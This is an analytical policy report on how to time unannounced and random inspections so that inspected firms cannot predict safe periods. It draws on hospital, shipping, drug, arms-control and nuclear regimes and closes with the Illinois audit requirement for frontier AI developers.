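Frontier AI developers differ from nursing homes and restaurants in ways that affect both the size of the problem and the chance of noticing it. Effect sizes measured in other industries should not be applied to AI developers, because those sizes depend on what a nurse costs, how quickly a kitchen can clean up and how close a county is to its pollution limit.

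Gaming was strongest where the inspected party had the most to lose and could change quickly, and this pattern is more likely to apply elsewhere. A large AI company has a lot at stake in an audit and plenty of staff to prepare for one. It could probably turn on extra logging or tighten access to a model within a day, as a restaurant can throw out spoiled food. Retraining a model or rebuilding security systems before the auditors arrive would be much harder. Unannounced inspections are therefore likely to matter more for checking daily practice than for checking the model itself.

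Large size alone is no reason to expect a firm to behave better between inspections. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference between large and small nursing homes in how effort changed over the inspection cycle. This is weak evidence about technology companies, which are much larger than even the largest nursing home.

Close observation by others may reduce gaming. Zou found no sign of cleaner air on the sixth day at sites where a daily monitor ran beside one that measured every sixth day, presumably because there was little to gain from clean air on that day alone. Journalists, customers and employees watch AI companies more closely than anyone watches a typical nursing home. But while a daily monitor measures the same thing as the intermittent one beside it, most of these observers see the products and an occasional leak, and seldom the internal safeguards that an auditor would check.

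A regulator with only a few companies would also have trouble detecting gaming. American states make about 15,500 nursing-home inspections a year, and detecting a change in mortality of 1 percent or less took several years of data. An auditor who visits six companies once a year would have only 60 visits after a decade, and the companies and their technology would have changed greatly in that time. That is too few visits to estimate how effort rises and falls between them. The auditor would instead need to compare each company's behavior before, during and after a visit, using records such as access logs.

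In a small industry, companies can also learn about visits from one another. If the same auditors visit the companies in turn, the rest may hear about the first visit and expect their own. Starting several visits on the same day would prevent this but would require more auditors at once, and few people have the necessary skills.

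## When two visits fall close together

When inspection dates are random, inspectors sometimes return to a site they left only the week before, and an unannounced visit can fall soon before or after a scheduled one. Close visits are more likely if several bodies inspect the same site without coordinating their plans, because two may arrive in the same week. Any visit can also interrupt an operation that becomes more dangerous when outsiders are present.

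### What a collision costs

Most American hospitals show that they meet federal safety standards by passing surveys from a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). To check the accreditors, state inspectors repeat the full survey at a sample of hospitals about 60 days later, without seeing the accreditor's report. The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, objected in a letter to CMS that a second full survey takes a great deal of staff time and disrupts the hospital's work on the findings of the first (AHA, 2024). A hospital can also change in 60 days, so a fault found in the second survey may not have existed during the first. The second survey therefore comes too soon for a hospital that is still making corrections, even though the interval is already too long for a clean comparison of the two teams.

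Two bodies that investigate the same matter can also contradict each other. A patient may complain about one incident to CMS, the state and the accreditor. AHA reports that hospitals have had several visits about a single incident, sometimes with different findings, and must pay for the accreditor's visit. AHA gives no figures, and its members would benefit from fewer inspections. Even so, contradictory findings are likely to delay repairs, because the hospital has to work out how to satisfy both teams.

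A visit during a delicate operation may cause harm as well as waste time. AHA says that hospitals ask accreditors to stay away during regional emergency drills, which need many of the same staff as a visit. It also mentions board meetings and compliance managers' medical appointments, when a visit would be inconvenient but not dangerous. A regulator can avoid visiting during drills and still visit during board meetings.

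### How often random visits collide

Suppose a site has one scheduled inspection a year and one unannounced visit on a uniformly random day, and two visits collide if they fall within 30 days of each other. The unannounced visit collides if it comes in the 30 days after one scheduled inspection or the 30 days before the next. These 60 days make up 16 percent of the year. With three such unannounced visits, the chance that all miss the 60 days is (305/365)³, or 58 percent, so at least one collides 42 percent of the time. The optimal plan for a single silent visit reduces the risk from 16 to about 9 percent, because it avoids the end of the year, when the next scheduled inspection is near.

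Now suppose that four bodies each make one week-long visit a year on independent random dates. Treat the year as a circle and hold the first body's date fixed. Every arrangement without an overlap corresponds to one in which visits take no time and the year has 365 − 28 = 337 days. The other three bodies therefore avoid all overlaps with probability (337/365)³, and the chance of at least one overlap is

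1 − (1 − 28/365)³ ≈ 21%.

Replacing 7 days with 30 in the same formula gives the chance that at least two visits start within 30 days of each other.

| Bodies, each with one visit a year | At least two visits overlap | At least two start within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 11% | 43% |
| 4 | 21% | 70% |
| 6 | 46% | 97% |

Visits probably overlap more often than this, since an accident or complaint can bring several bodies to a site in the same week. A visit is less likely to overlap a delicate operation if the site has few such operations. A week-long visit on a random date has a 17/365 chance, or about 5 percent, of overlapping a given ten-day operation. With four such visits a year, the chance that at least one overlaps it is 17 percent.

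A single inspectorate with a constant hazard also produces clusters. If it averages four visits a year, the chance that the next visit comes within 30 days is 1 − e^(−4 × 30/365), or 28 percent, and the chance that it takes more than six months is e^(−2), or 14 percent. The inspectorate should expect about one return within 30 days each year and one gap of over six months every two years. Tomorrow is always the most likely day for the next visit, because the next visit can fall on a later day only if none happens before then.

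Clusters and long gaps both occur because past visits have no influence on future ones. An inspectorate can prevent them only by letting the date of the last visit affect the date of the next. A site that knows or guesses the rule can then use it to predict inspections.

### When a quick return is useful

A second visit within weeks adds little if the first team saw the site in its normal state and missed nothing. But nursing homes, for example, bring in extra staff for inspections and send them away as soon as the inspection ends. An inspector who returned unannounced three days later would see ordinary staffing, and the difference between the two visits would show how much the home had changed for the first one. Even occasional quick returns can discourage a site from undoing its improvements once the inspectors leave.

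A second visit soon after the first can also catch violations the first team missed, provided that the second team draws a fresh sample. If each visit misses a violation half the time, the chance that both miss it is 25 percent.

Drug testers in sport sometimes deliberately return soon after a visit. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for testing athletes, and its biological passport tracks each athlete's test results over time to reveal unusual changes. WADA's *International Standard for Testing* lets the experts who review a passport ask for another sample within a short time. An athlete who has just given blood may not know that the result looked odd, and so has little reason to expect the testers back. A strict minimum gap between visits would rule out these follow-ups, so it needs an exception for visits with a specific cause.

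### What the remedies give away

The simplest remedy is a minimum gap, such as a rule that no visit may come within 30 days of the last. But if the site knows the rule, then for 30 days after every visit it can commit violations that leave no trace without being caught. These days make up 8 percent of the year with one annual visit and 33 percent with four. Visits often fall close together only when they are frequent, which is also when a minimum gap gives the site the most days without risk of a visit.

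Choosing one random date per quarter spreads visits more evenly. Only 5 percent of visits come within 30 days of the previous one, as when one falls in late March and the next in early April, and no interval exceeds six months. But after each visit, a violator is safe from inspection for the rest of the quarter, which on average adds up to half the year. A violator who needs 30 safe days can wait for a visit that comes at least 30 days before the quarter ends. This happens in about two-thirds of quarters, so the violator gets at least one chance in 99 percent of years.

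An inspectorate could keep a minimum gap secret, but sites may work it out from experience. With four visits a year at a constant hazard, the chance that ten intervals in a row all exceed 30 days is about 4 percent. A site that has seen ten such intervals, which takes two and a half years, can therefore be fairly confident that there is a gap. Six sites that compare notes would need only about five months. At one visit a year, a single site would need 40 years to become equally confident, so a secret gap can last if visits are rare and nobody leaks it.

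The inspectorate can also make quick returns rare without ruling them out. Suppose the chance of a visit is 0.25 percent a day for the first 30 days after a visit and about 1.5 percent a day after that, which still averages four visits a year. Only 7 percent of visits then follow another within 30 days. A site that breaks the rules for 30 days after each of four visits has a 26 percent chance of being discovered at least once, compared with 73 percent under a constant hazard and zero under a known gap. In the deterrence model used earlier, a 7 percent chance of detection deters a single violation only if the penalty is at least about 13 times the gain.

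The table compares these rules for an average of four visits a year.

| Rule | Next visit within 30 days | Next visit after more than six months | Days the site knows are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 28% | 14% | 0% |
| Known 30-day gap, then constant hazard | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| One random date per quarter | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Low hazard for 30 days, then a higher one | 7% | 10% | 0% |

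Keeping the chance of another visit low, but above zero, for a while after each inspection seems the best compromise where violations are short and leave no trace. This prevents three-quarters of the visits that would otherwise follow closely on the last one, and the inspectorate can publish the rule without creating a day when operators know no inspector will come. Quarterly dates are better where violations leave lasting traces and the regulator needs recent reports.

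Merging an unannounced visit with a scheduled one avoids having two visits close together. The European Union allows this for makers of medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires an independent certifier, called a notified body, to audit each maker of higher-risk devices at least once a year. The notified body must also make a random unannounced audit at least once every five years, and may combine it with a yearly audit. An earlier European Commission recommendation had called for unannounced audits in addition to the regular ones.

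A merged visit remains a surprise only if its date varies. Auditors can keep it a surprise, and avoid a second trip later, by bringing the yearly audit forward to a random date.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) would replace the random audits with unannounced or short-notice ones prompted by safety concerns or a request from an authority. Notified bodies could still merge these with regular audits, but if they wait for the yearly audit to do so, a safety problem may go unexamined for months.

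### Keeping visits away from delicate operations

Some accreditors have let hospitals name dates on which they would prefer not to have a survey. The Joint Commission, an American accreditor, lets organizations choose some "avoid" dates, according to its *Preparing for Your Next Survey*. It surveys them again 18 to 36 months after their initial survey, usually in the last nine months of that window, which contain about 195 working days. If a hospital rules out 15 of those days, the chance of a survey starting on each remaining day rises only from 0.51 to 0.56 percent.

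AHA is therefore right that a few blackout dates hardly help a hospital guess when surveyors will come. But the hospital chooses those dates and knows that surveyors will not come on them, so it could choose the two weeks in which it expects to be short of nurses.

CMS has rejected blackout dates. Writing for the agency in *Guidance on Unannounced Surveys, Blackout Dates, and Complaint Investigations*, Wright and Cooper (2023) told accreditors that hospitals must be ready for a survey at all times. They also objected to policies under which an accreditor considers a hospital's preferred dates without promising to respect them. This second objection goes further than deterrence requires, since a hospital with no guarantee could still be surveyed on the days it hoped to avoid. AHA asked CMS to limit the number of blackout dates and review the accreditors' criteria rather than ban the dates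 altogether.

CMS wrote in its June 2026 final rule that some providers know when a survey is due. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* quotes the agency as explaining that an accreditor may come in the same week or month every cycle, or may have narrowed its schedule through blackout days. Accreditors will have to schedule surveys so that facilities cannot predict them, according to ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026).

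To protect a delicate operation without promising to stay away, inspectors can arrive as planned, begin with records and interviews, and enter the sensitive area once the operation is over. A site that invents a drill to delay them then gains a few hours instead of two weeks without inspections. Inspectors can make even that delay harder to get by asking for proof that the site planned the drill before they arrived.

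### How inspecting bodies coordinate

CMS will replace repeat surveys of hospitals with joint visits. State inspectors will accompany the accreditor's team and assess its work directly, to reduce the burden on hospitals, according to the health care engineering society ASHE. CMS (2026) says the new rules take effect a year after their publication in June 2026. Comparisons between the two teams will be fairer because both will see the same hospital on the same day. But accreditors who know that state inspectors are watching may work more carefully than usual, and hospitals will no longer face the small risk of a second full survey 60 days later. Joint visits also will not prevent duplicate complaint investigations, which AHA wants CMS to prevent by coordinating with the states.

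Ship inspections are harder to coordinate, because one ship may call at ports in several countries within a month. The Paris MoU, an agreement among maritime authorities, counts an inspection in any member's port for the whole region. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship becomes due for a periodic inspection 5 to 6 months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. The authorities share a database called THETIS, which stores port calls and recalculates every ship's priority daily, according to EMSA's *Port State Control inspection Database*. The Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* adds that the database shows national authorities which ships are due and what earlier inspections found. A ship that has had a routine inspection in Rotterdam therefore normally won't have another in Hamburg the following week.

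This system avoids duplication but leaves a long, known gap. The owner of a standard-risk ship can expect ten months without a periodic inspection, and the owner of a low-risk ship two years, although overriding or unexpected factors can trigger additional inspections. The end of the gap is also predictable. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*, a ship whose period has expired must be inspected at its next port call, though authorities may inspect it earlier. Long gaps probably do less harm at sea than in a laboratory, since a corroded hull or a missing lifeboat will still be visible at the next inspection.

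Drug testers in sport have to coordinate their tests while keeping them a surprise to athletes. An athlete may fall under both an international federation and a national agency, and the World Anti-Doping Agency requires these bodies to coordinate their testing plans and avoid unnecessary repetition. The bodies must also consider using what they save by doing so to test more athletes. The World DanceSport Federation explains that they can plan, coordinate and order tests in a shared database called ADAMS.

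Records of past tests would not be enough on their own, because testers have 21 days to enter most samples in ADAMS. If two bodies each tested an athlete at random three times a year and relied only on these records, about 16 percent of one body's tests would be followed by a test from the other within 21 days, possibly before the record appeared. The deadline for the biological passport's blood samples is five days, which reduces the figure to 4 percent.

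European countries also share a central database for ramp inspections, which are checks of aircraft on the ground between flights. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, analyzes the data regularly, publishes information about which aircraft deserve priority, and advises countries to use that information in their annual programs. This directs inspectors to the aircraft that most need checking, but it could send inspectors from several countries to the same one. To avoid this, inspectors need to check who has examined an aircraft recently.

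A confidential calendar of future visits would let inspection bodies prevent overlaps, but the wider the spacing between visits, the more a site can infer about when it won't be inspected. If four bodies each visit once a year and only avoid overlaps, a site learns just that no second team will arrive during a visit. If they also keep the 30 days after each visit free, a site that knows this can expect 120 days a year without inspectors.

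Sharing dates also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose five people in each body can see the calendar, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing a date. The chance of a leak is about 5 percent with one body and 18 percent with four. The bodies can reduce this risk by using a calendar that shows only whether a proposed date is free. The calendar should also log every request, so that nobody can search the whole year unnoticed.

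## Timing rules in existing inspection regimes

Few inspection laws include probabilities. Most set a minimum or maximum number of visits, a period within which the next visit is due, or a length of notice. The inspected party can work out from these limits when it is safe from inspection.

### A secret plan with a minimum count

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires yearly audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices, plus random unannounced audits at least once every five years. The notified body must draw up a plan for the unannounced audits but "shall not disclose it to the manufacturer".

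Secrecy about the schedule matters because one unannounced audit every five years is only a minimum. A maker that has just had one cannot rule out another next month. But if it learns that its notified body makes exactly one in each fixed five-year period, it can relax from the audit until the period ends, which is two and a half years on average. The maker can predict less if the notified body counts the five years from the last unannounced audit and picks a random date within them. The chance of an unannounced audit is then 20 percent in the first year and rises to 100 percent in the fifth if none has come before.

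At the minimum rate, an unannounced audit has only a 1.6 percent chance of falling within a given 30-day violation. In the deterrence model used earlier, the penalty would have to be about 60 times the gain to deter the violation. It may well be that large, because the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the maker's certificate if a tested device differs from the approved design, and a maker without a certificate cannot sell the device in the EU.

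Auditors can also find violations that ended before they arrived. They test samples from the production line, devices taken from the market, or both. A faulty batch made in March may still be in hospital storerooms in June. The five-year minimum therefore offers more protection against faulty products than against violations that produce no defective devices, such as a month of skipped hygiene checks in which every device was sound.

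The EU used to expect more frequent surprise audits. According to DQS, a German notified body, the European Commission's 2013 recommendation called for at least one every three years, and more for high-risk products. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, adds that these audits were to follow an unpredictable schedule, last at least a day and involve at least two auditors. Manufacturers had to keep their notified body informed of their production schedule, because an auditor learns little when the production line is idle. Some manufacturers found this difficult. In a list of manufacturers' questions published by the notified body BSI (2014), one company said it could hardly forecast its production more than two weeks ahead.

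### Surprise only when there is cause for concern

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to simplify these rules. It would replace random audits with unannounced or short-notice ones prompted by safety data or an authority's request, and remove the five-year minimum and the secret plan. It would also let notified bodies conduct regular audits every 24 months instead of every 12 if earlier audits went well and safety data raised no concerns. Testing samples during an unannounced audit would become optional.

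A maker with a clean record could then go two years without an audit, and would know a surprise audit was unlikely unless something went wrong. This avoids visits to companies that probably comply. But a for-cause audit usually depends on someone noticing a problem first, and with medical devices that person may be an injured patient. If a factory shortens its sterilization cycle, for example, the safety data will look normal until infections appear. In the terms used earlier, the detection time would be longer than the critical time.

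Opinions on the proposal largely follow each group's interests. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) welcomes more targeted audits based on risk and past compliance. In *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects companies to welcome the changes too. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies that earn fees from audits, objects to a "cumulative and systematic reduction of preventive regulatory safeguards" (quoted in RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*).

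Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) suggests a compromise with three levels of surveillance. Every maker would start at the highest level. It could move to the medium level after about three years without a serious incident, major fault, late correction or similar problem, and to the lowest after six. A new problem could send it back to the highest level immediately. A maker at the lowest level would therefore risk six years of closer surveillance over a single serious lapse, which gives it a reason to comply even when audits are rare.

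Team-NB would also define "for-cause" broadly. A notified body could act on specific information about faults, incidents or major changes at the company, and would consider credible reports from employees when setting the level of surveillance. Employee reports would help with violations that staff notice before patients do.

The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament must vote before negotiations with the member states can begin. Even if the random minimum is dropped, the Commission could later adopt detailed rules on how notified bodies conduct unannounced audits, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out.

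### Dates that must vary from year to year

To protect investors' money, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) custody rule requires most investment advisers with custody of client assets to undergo a surprise examination by an independent accountant every year. An adviser has custody if it holds its clients' money or securities, or has the power to take possession of them. The accountant chooses the date without notice, and the rule, as quoted by the compliance company COMPLY, requires the date to be "irregular from year to year".

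Guidance from the SEC (2010) tells accountants to verify that a qualified custodian, such as a bank, holds the assets in separate accounts under the clients' names. Stolen money usually stays missing, so even an examination on a known date would find many thefts. A surprise examination helps catch an adviser who could borrow enough to replace the missing money for a day.

Some accountants have conducted their surprise examinations of investment advisers at the same time every year. SEC staff treated this as evidence that an examination was not really a surprise, according to Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules*. An accountant may fall into this habit without meaning to help anyone cheat, because a quiet month suits both sides. The adviser is also the accountant's client, so it is harder for the accountant to insist on an inconvenient date.

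The rule requires one examination per calendar year, so even when accountants follow it, an adviser examined in February can expect no other examination until January. If the dates are random, this safe period averages half the year. An adviser who has seen no accountant by the end of November knows one will come in December. Consecutive examinations can also be almost two years apart, if one falls in early January and the next in late December of the following year.

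An accountant who takes "irregular" to mean that no examination may fall in the same month as the last one lets the adviser know which month is safe next year. Random dates would sometimes repeat a month. If every month is equally likely, the chance that two consecutive annual examinations fall in the same month at least once in ten years is 54 percent. To prove that such a repetition was a coincidence, accountants could draw the dates at random and keep a record of the draw.

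The exceptions are also based on risk. The SEC (2025) exempts advisers from the surprise examination if they have custody only because they can deduct their own fees from client accounts. Many funds can also avoid it by having an annual financial audit and sending the results to investors. An adviser newly subject to the rule must have its first examination within six months, according to BerryDunn's *Surprise examinations*.

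### Windows that depend on risk

Black Sea states use the same system of risk-based windows as the Paris MoU, but with different lengths, according to Maritime Professional's *Black Sea MOU*.

The table shows how much of the time a shipowner can rule out a periodic inspection, assuming that inspections are spread evenly over each window and the ship calls at a port often enough.

| Ship's risk | Paris window after last inspection | Time before window opens | Black Sea window | Time before window opens |
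|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5–6 months | 91% | 2–4 months | 67% |
| Standard | 10–12 months | 91% | 5–8 months | 77% |
| Low | 24–36 months | 80% | 9–18 months | 67% |

The Black Sea windows are wide compared with the time before they open, so they leave owners less certainty. The Paris authorities could get much of the same benefit without making more inspections. For standard-risk ships, a window of 4 to 18 months would keep the present 11-month average but cut the predictable period from 91 to 36 percent of the time. Some ships would wait longer for an inspection.

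In both regions, a ship can be inspected even during the safe period shown in the table. Authorities can make additional inspections, and according to Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, port states keep the right to inspect a foreign ship at any time. But an owner whose ship has had no accident and attracted no complaint can still make a good guess about when the next inspection will come.

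Risk-based windows partly offset this predictability by rewarding good conduct. A high-risk ship has about six periodic inspections in three years, while a low-risk ship may have only one. A ship detained in port loses its low-risk status for 36 months. Transportstyrelsen adds that the profile also reflects the record of the company's whole fleet, so a neglected lifeboat on one ship can bring inspectors to the company's other ships sooner. Owners therefore have a reason to maintain their ships during the safe period, provided that damage from neglect would still be visible when the window opens.

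### Quotas with short notice

Arms-control treaties often limit the number of inspections, because every state that inspects others must also accept inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Inspectors randomly select plants that make these chemicals, favoring those that pose more risk, and must give at least 120 hours' notice.

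Under the convention, no Schedule 3 plant may have more than two of these visits a year. The annual total for a country's Schedule 3 plants and certain other chemical plants may not exceed 20, or three plus 5 percent of the number of such plants it has declared, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such plants can thus have at most eight inspections a year, so the average plant has at most an 8 percent chance of a visit. Plant managers know that a visit is unlikely in any given year and that they will have five days to prepare.

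Any member state that suspects a violation of the convention can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and may then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, so the total warning can again reach five days. To keep evidence from being driven away, the host must start recording every vehicle leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The right to request one may still have deterred some violations, but after decades without a challenge inspection, states have little reason to expect one.

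New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspecting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice, but it named the base only after its team had landed. Every base therefore had to be ready, and the chosen base had much less than 32 hours to prepare. An inspectorate that oversees a company with several sites could use the same method.

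An inspection quota creates a safe period for the inspected side once the inspectors have used it up. The United States and Russia made 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the quotas for the treaty's first nine years allowed 324. They therefore used almost every visit they had, and in most years each side could count the other's inspections and tell when none remained. An inspectorate can avoid this by saving one or two visits for the end of the year, although any it doesn't use are wasted.

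Inspection quotas did little harm to New START's main purpose because a missile silo or submarine that exceeds the agreed limit stays visible for years, and satellites could watch for changes between visits.

### Permanent inspectors and periodic tests

American nuclear power plants have both resident inspectors and exercises on dates known in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases the inspectors at the plants, where they have their own offices and watch daily work. Under the NRC's rules as of 2025, a plant had to give them the same immediate access as its regular employees once they had met the security and radiation protection requirements. It also had to make sure that nobody announced an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site.

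The ban on announcements addresses a weakness of continuous presence. Staff at a plant soon recognize the inspector's car and know when she usually has lunch. If a guard could radio ahead, staff could put the control room in order before she arrived. With the ban, she can still surprise staff in a particular room, even when they know she is at the plant.

Security exercises, by contrast, need to be announced in advance. By law, the NRC must arrange a force-on-force exercise at each plant at least once every three years. Mock attackers try to reach and disable equipment that the plant needs to prevent a meltdown, while the plant's guards try to stop them. An unannounced attack by people with realistic weapons could get someone killed. The plant also needs time to arrange a full shift of other guards to protect it from real attackers during the exercise.

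Because the plant knows the date in advance, the exercise shows whether prepared guards can defend it, but not whether the night shift is awake on an ordinary night. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because a plant that loses with weeks to prepare would probably do no better without them. The next exercise may be up to three years away, and mainly the resident inspectors can notice if training lapses in between.

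### From announced to unannounced visits

FDA inspectors usually arrive unannounced at American drug plants, but plants abroad have often had weeks of warning. Inspectors need visas, flights and sometimes interpreters, and the FDA cannot force a factory in another country to let them in. A plant that knows the date can clean its production rooms and shred or rewrite records that show failed tests.

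In 2014, the FDA began trying short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious classification rose by almost 60 percent. The FDA ended the program in 2015 and did not replace it for several years.

The increase fits the results from restaurants in Los Angeles and Las Vegas, but it is weaker evidence because the FDA did not randomly assign plants to visits with and without notice. Inspectors who suspected fraud in the Indian drug industry may have chosen worse plants or searched harder than before. In 2022, the U.S. Government Accountability Office urged the FDA to design its planned new pilots in India and China so that the agency could evaluate the results.

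The FDA announced in May 2025 that it would make more use of unannounced inspections at foreign plants. It said that it makes about 12,000 inspections a year in the United States and 3,000 abroad, and that it finds serious problems more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign plants had advance notice. This comparison does not measure the effect of notice, because foreign and American plants differ in many other ways, but it suggests that notice did not allow foreign plants to hide every problem. The FDA also wanted its inspectors to turn down travel arrangements from the companies they inspect, since a company that makes the arrangements knows when the inspectors will arrive.

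### Which rules leave a safe period

The table compares the predictability and notice of routine visits under each regime.

| Regime | When a site can rule out a routine visit | Warning before a visit |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices, current rules | Never with certainty, if the plan stays secret | None for random audits |
| EU medical devices, proposed rules | Between audits 12 or 24 months apart | Known in advance |
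| U.S. investment advisers | After the examination until the end of the year, if the accountant does the minimum | None |
| Ships under the Paris MoU | Until the window opens, barring unexpected factors | Depends on when the ship calls at a port |
| Schedule 3 chemical plants | After two visits in a year | At least 120 hours |
| New START | After the other side's 18th inspection of the year | At least 32 hours for the country, less for the base |
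| U.S. nuclear plants | Never for daily work; up to three years for security exercises | None for resident inspectors, weeks for exercises |

The current EU rule for medical devices comes closest to guarding against both slack and window-dressing, though its minimum rate is very low.

### What entry without notice requires

A surprise inspection doesn't work if the site can keep inspectors out until it has tidied up. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but it allowed inspectors to get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they show a judge that they chose the business under a neutral general plan.

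A neutral plan can be random, so the ruling is compatible with the timing rules discussed earlier. Inspectors can also get the warrant before they set out, without telling the business. If they wait to request one until the owner refuses entry, the owner gains hours or days.

The US Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard that dismantled cars, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. The last condition refers to the "certainty and regularity" of inspections. Owners must know that the law subjects them to inspections and what inspectors may look at, but they need not know when inspectors will come. The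 law in *Burger* limited visits to business hours, and a site under this kind of limit can still commit violations at night.

The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels were not among them, and the rule gave them no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. But the Court allowed the police to guard a register while the hotel waits for a hearing, if they reasonably suspect that someone may tamper with it. Securing evidence this way preserves most of the benefit of surprise even when a legal dispute delays the search.

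Many regimes require companies to consent to inspections in advance. A European device maker must authorize all necessary audits as part of its certification, and an American investment adviser signs a written agreement with the accountant who inspects it. Refusing entry then puts the company's certificate or registration at risk, so inspectors do not need a court order. This works as long as the company would rather let inspectors find a violation than lose that certificate or registration.

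The penalty for delaying an inspection should also outweigh what the inspected company gains from the delay. Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The FDA can then keep it out of the country, which gives the agency some power over foreign factories, where American warrants don't apply. Leaks need a separate penalty. Anyone who gives unauthorized advance notice of a federal workplace safety inspection can go to prison for up to six months.

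Companies and states also have legitimate secrets, and protecting them takes time. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. Inspectors can then choose at random which rooms to enter. If the host keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation there. Under New START, hosts could cover their warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

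These protections are one reason the host in a challenge inspection gets up to 108 hours before it must open the site. But the delay could also help a violator. A site can reduce this conflict by agreeing with the inspectors beforehand on what it may cover and how they will check what is underneath. The FDA instead relies mainly on its staff to keep secrets, and an official who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorization commits a crime.

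The need for safety escorts can also delay an inspection. A visitor to a chemical plant may need protective clothing, a briefing and an escort who knows where the hazards are. If only one trained escort is on duty, the site can stall inspectors by sending that person home when they arrive. A regulator can prevent this by requiring an escort on every shift, or by training its inspectors in advance so they can enter alone, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors.

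## What current audits of frontier AI developers say about timing

Most of the rules for auditing frontier AI developers date from 2025 and 2026. They cover in some detail who may audit a company and what the company must show the auditor, but contain little about when the auditor comes. Where a law doesn't set a date, the company and its auditor will agree on one.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

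Illinois has the most definite rule. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it requires a yearly third-party audit, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Act applies this requirement to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

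From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. The Act sets no audit date, no minimum or maximum gap between audits and no notice period, and it does not mention unannounced visits. Because "annually" describes how often the company hires an auditor, a company that counts by calendar year might have one audit in January 2028 and the next in December 2029. American investment advisers have the same leeway with their surprise examinations.

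The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. But the two can still agree on a convenient month, and an auditor who insists on a month the developer dislikes might not get the contract next year.

Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may make them read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These limits protect trade secrets and model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. They also make unannounced inspections harder, because auditors depend on company staff for access. Auditors who cannot keep copies will find it hard to compare one year's records with the next.

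The audit checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, among other duties. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. Some of this leaves lasting evidence, such as a signed decision to release a model. But an auditor who wants to know who had access to the weights on a given night needs that night's logs, and the Act does not impose a general duty to keep them.

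A yearly audit can also be slow to reveal a violation. Suppose the auditor works through January and February each year, and a company stops following its security rules on March 1. The auditor returns the next January and delivers the report at the end of February. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. State officials might first learn of the violation 13 months after it began.

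Other duties in the Act have shorter deadlines. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, though it may propose another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the company writes these reports itself, and an incident does not trigger an extra audit. The Act also protects employees who report dangers or violations. A tip can prompt the Attorney General to sue, but the Act does not provide for state inspectors to visit the company.

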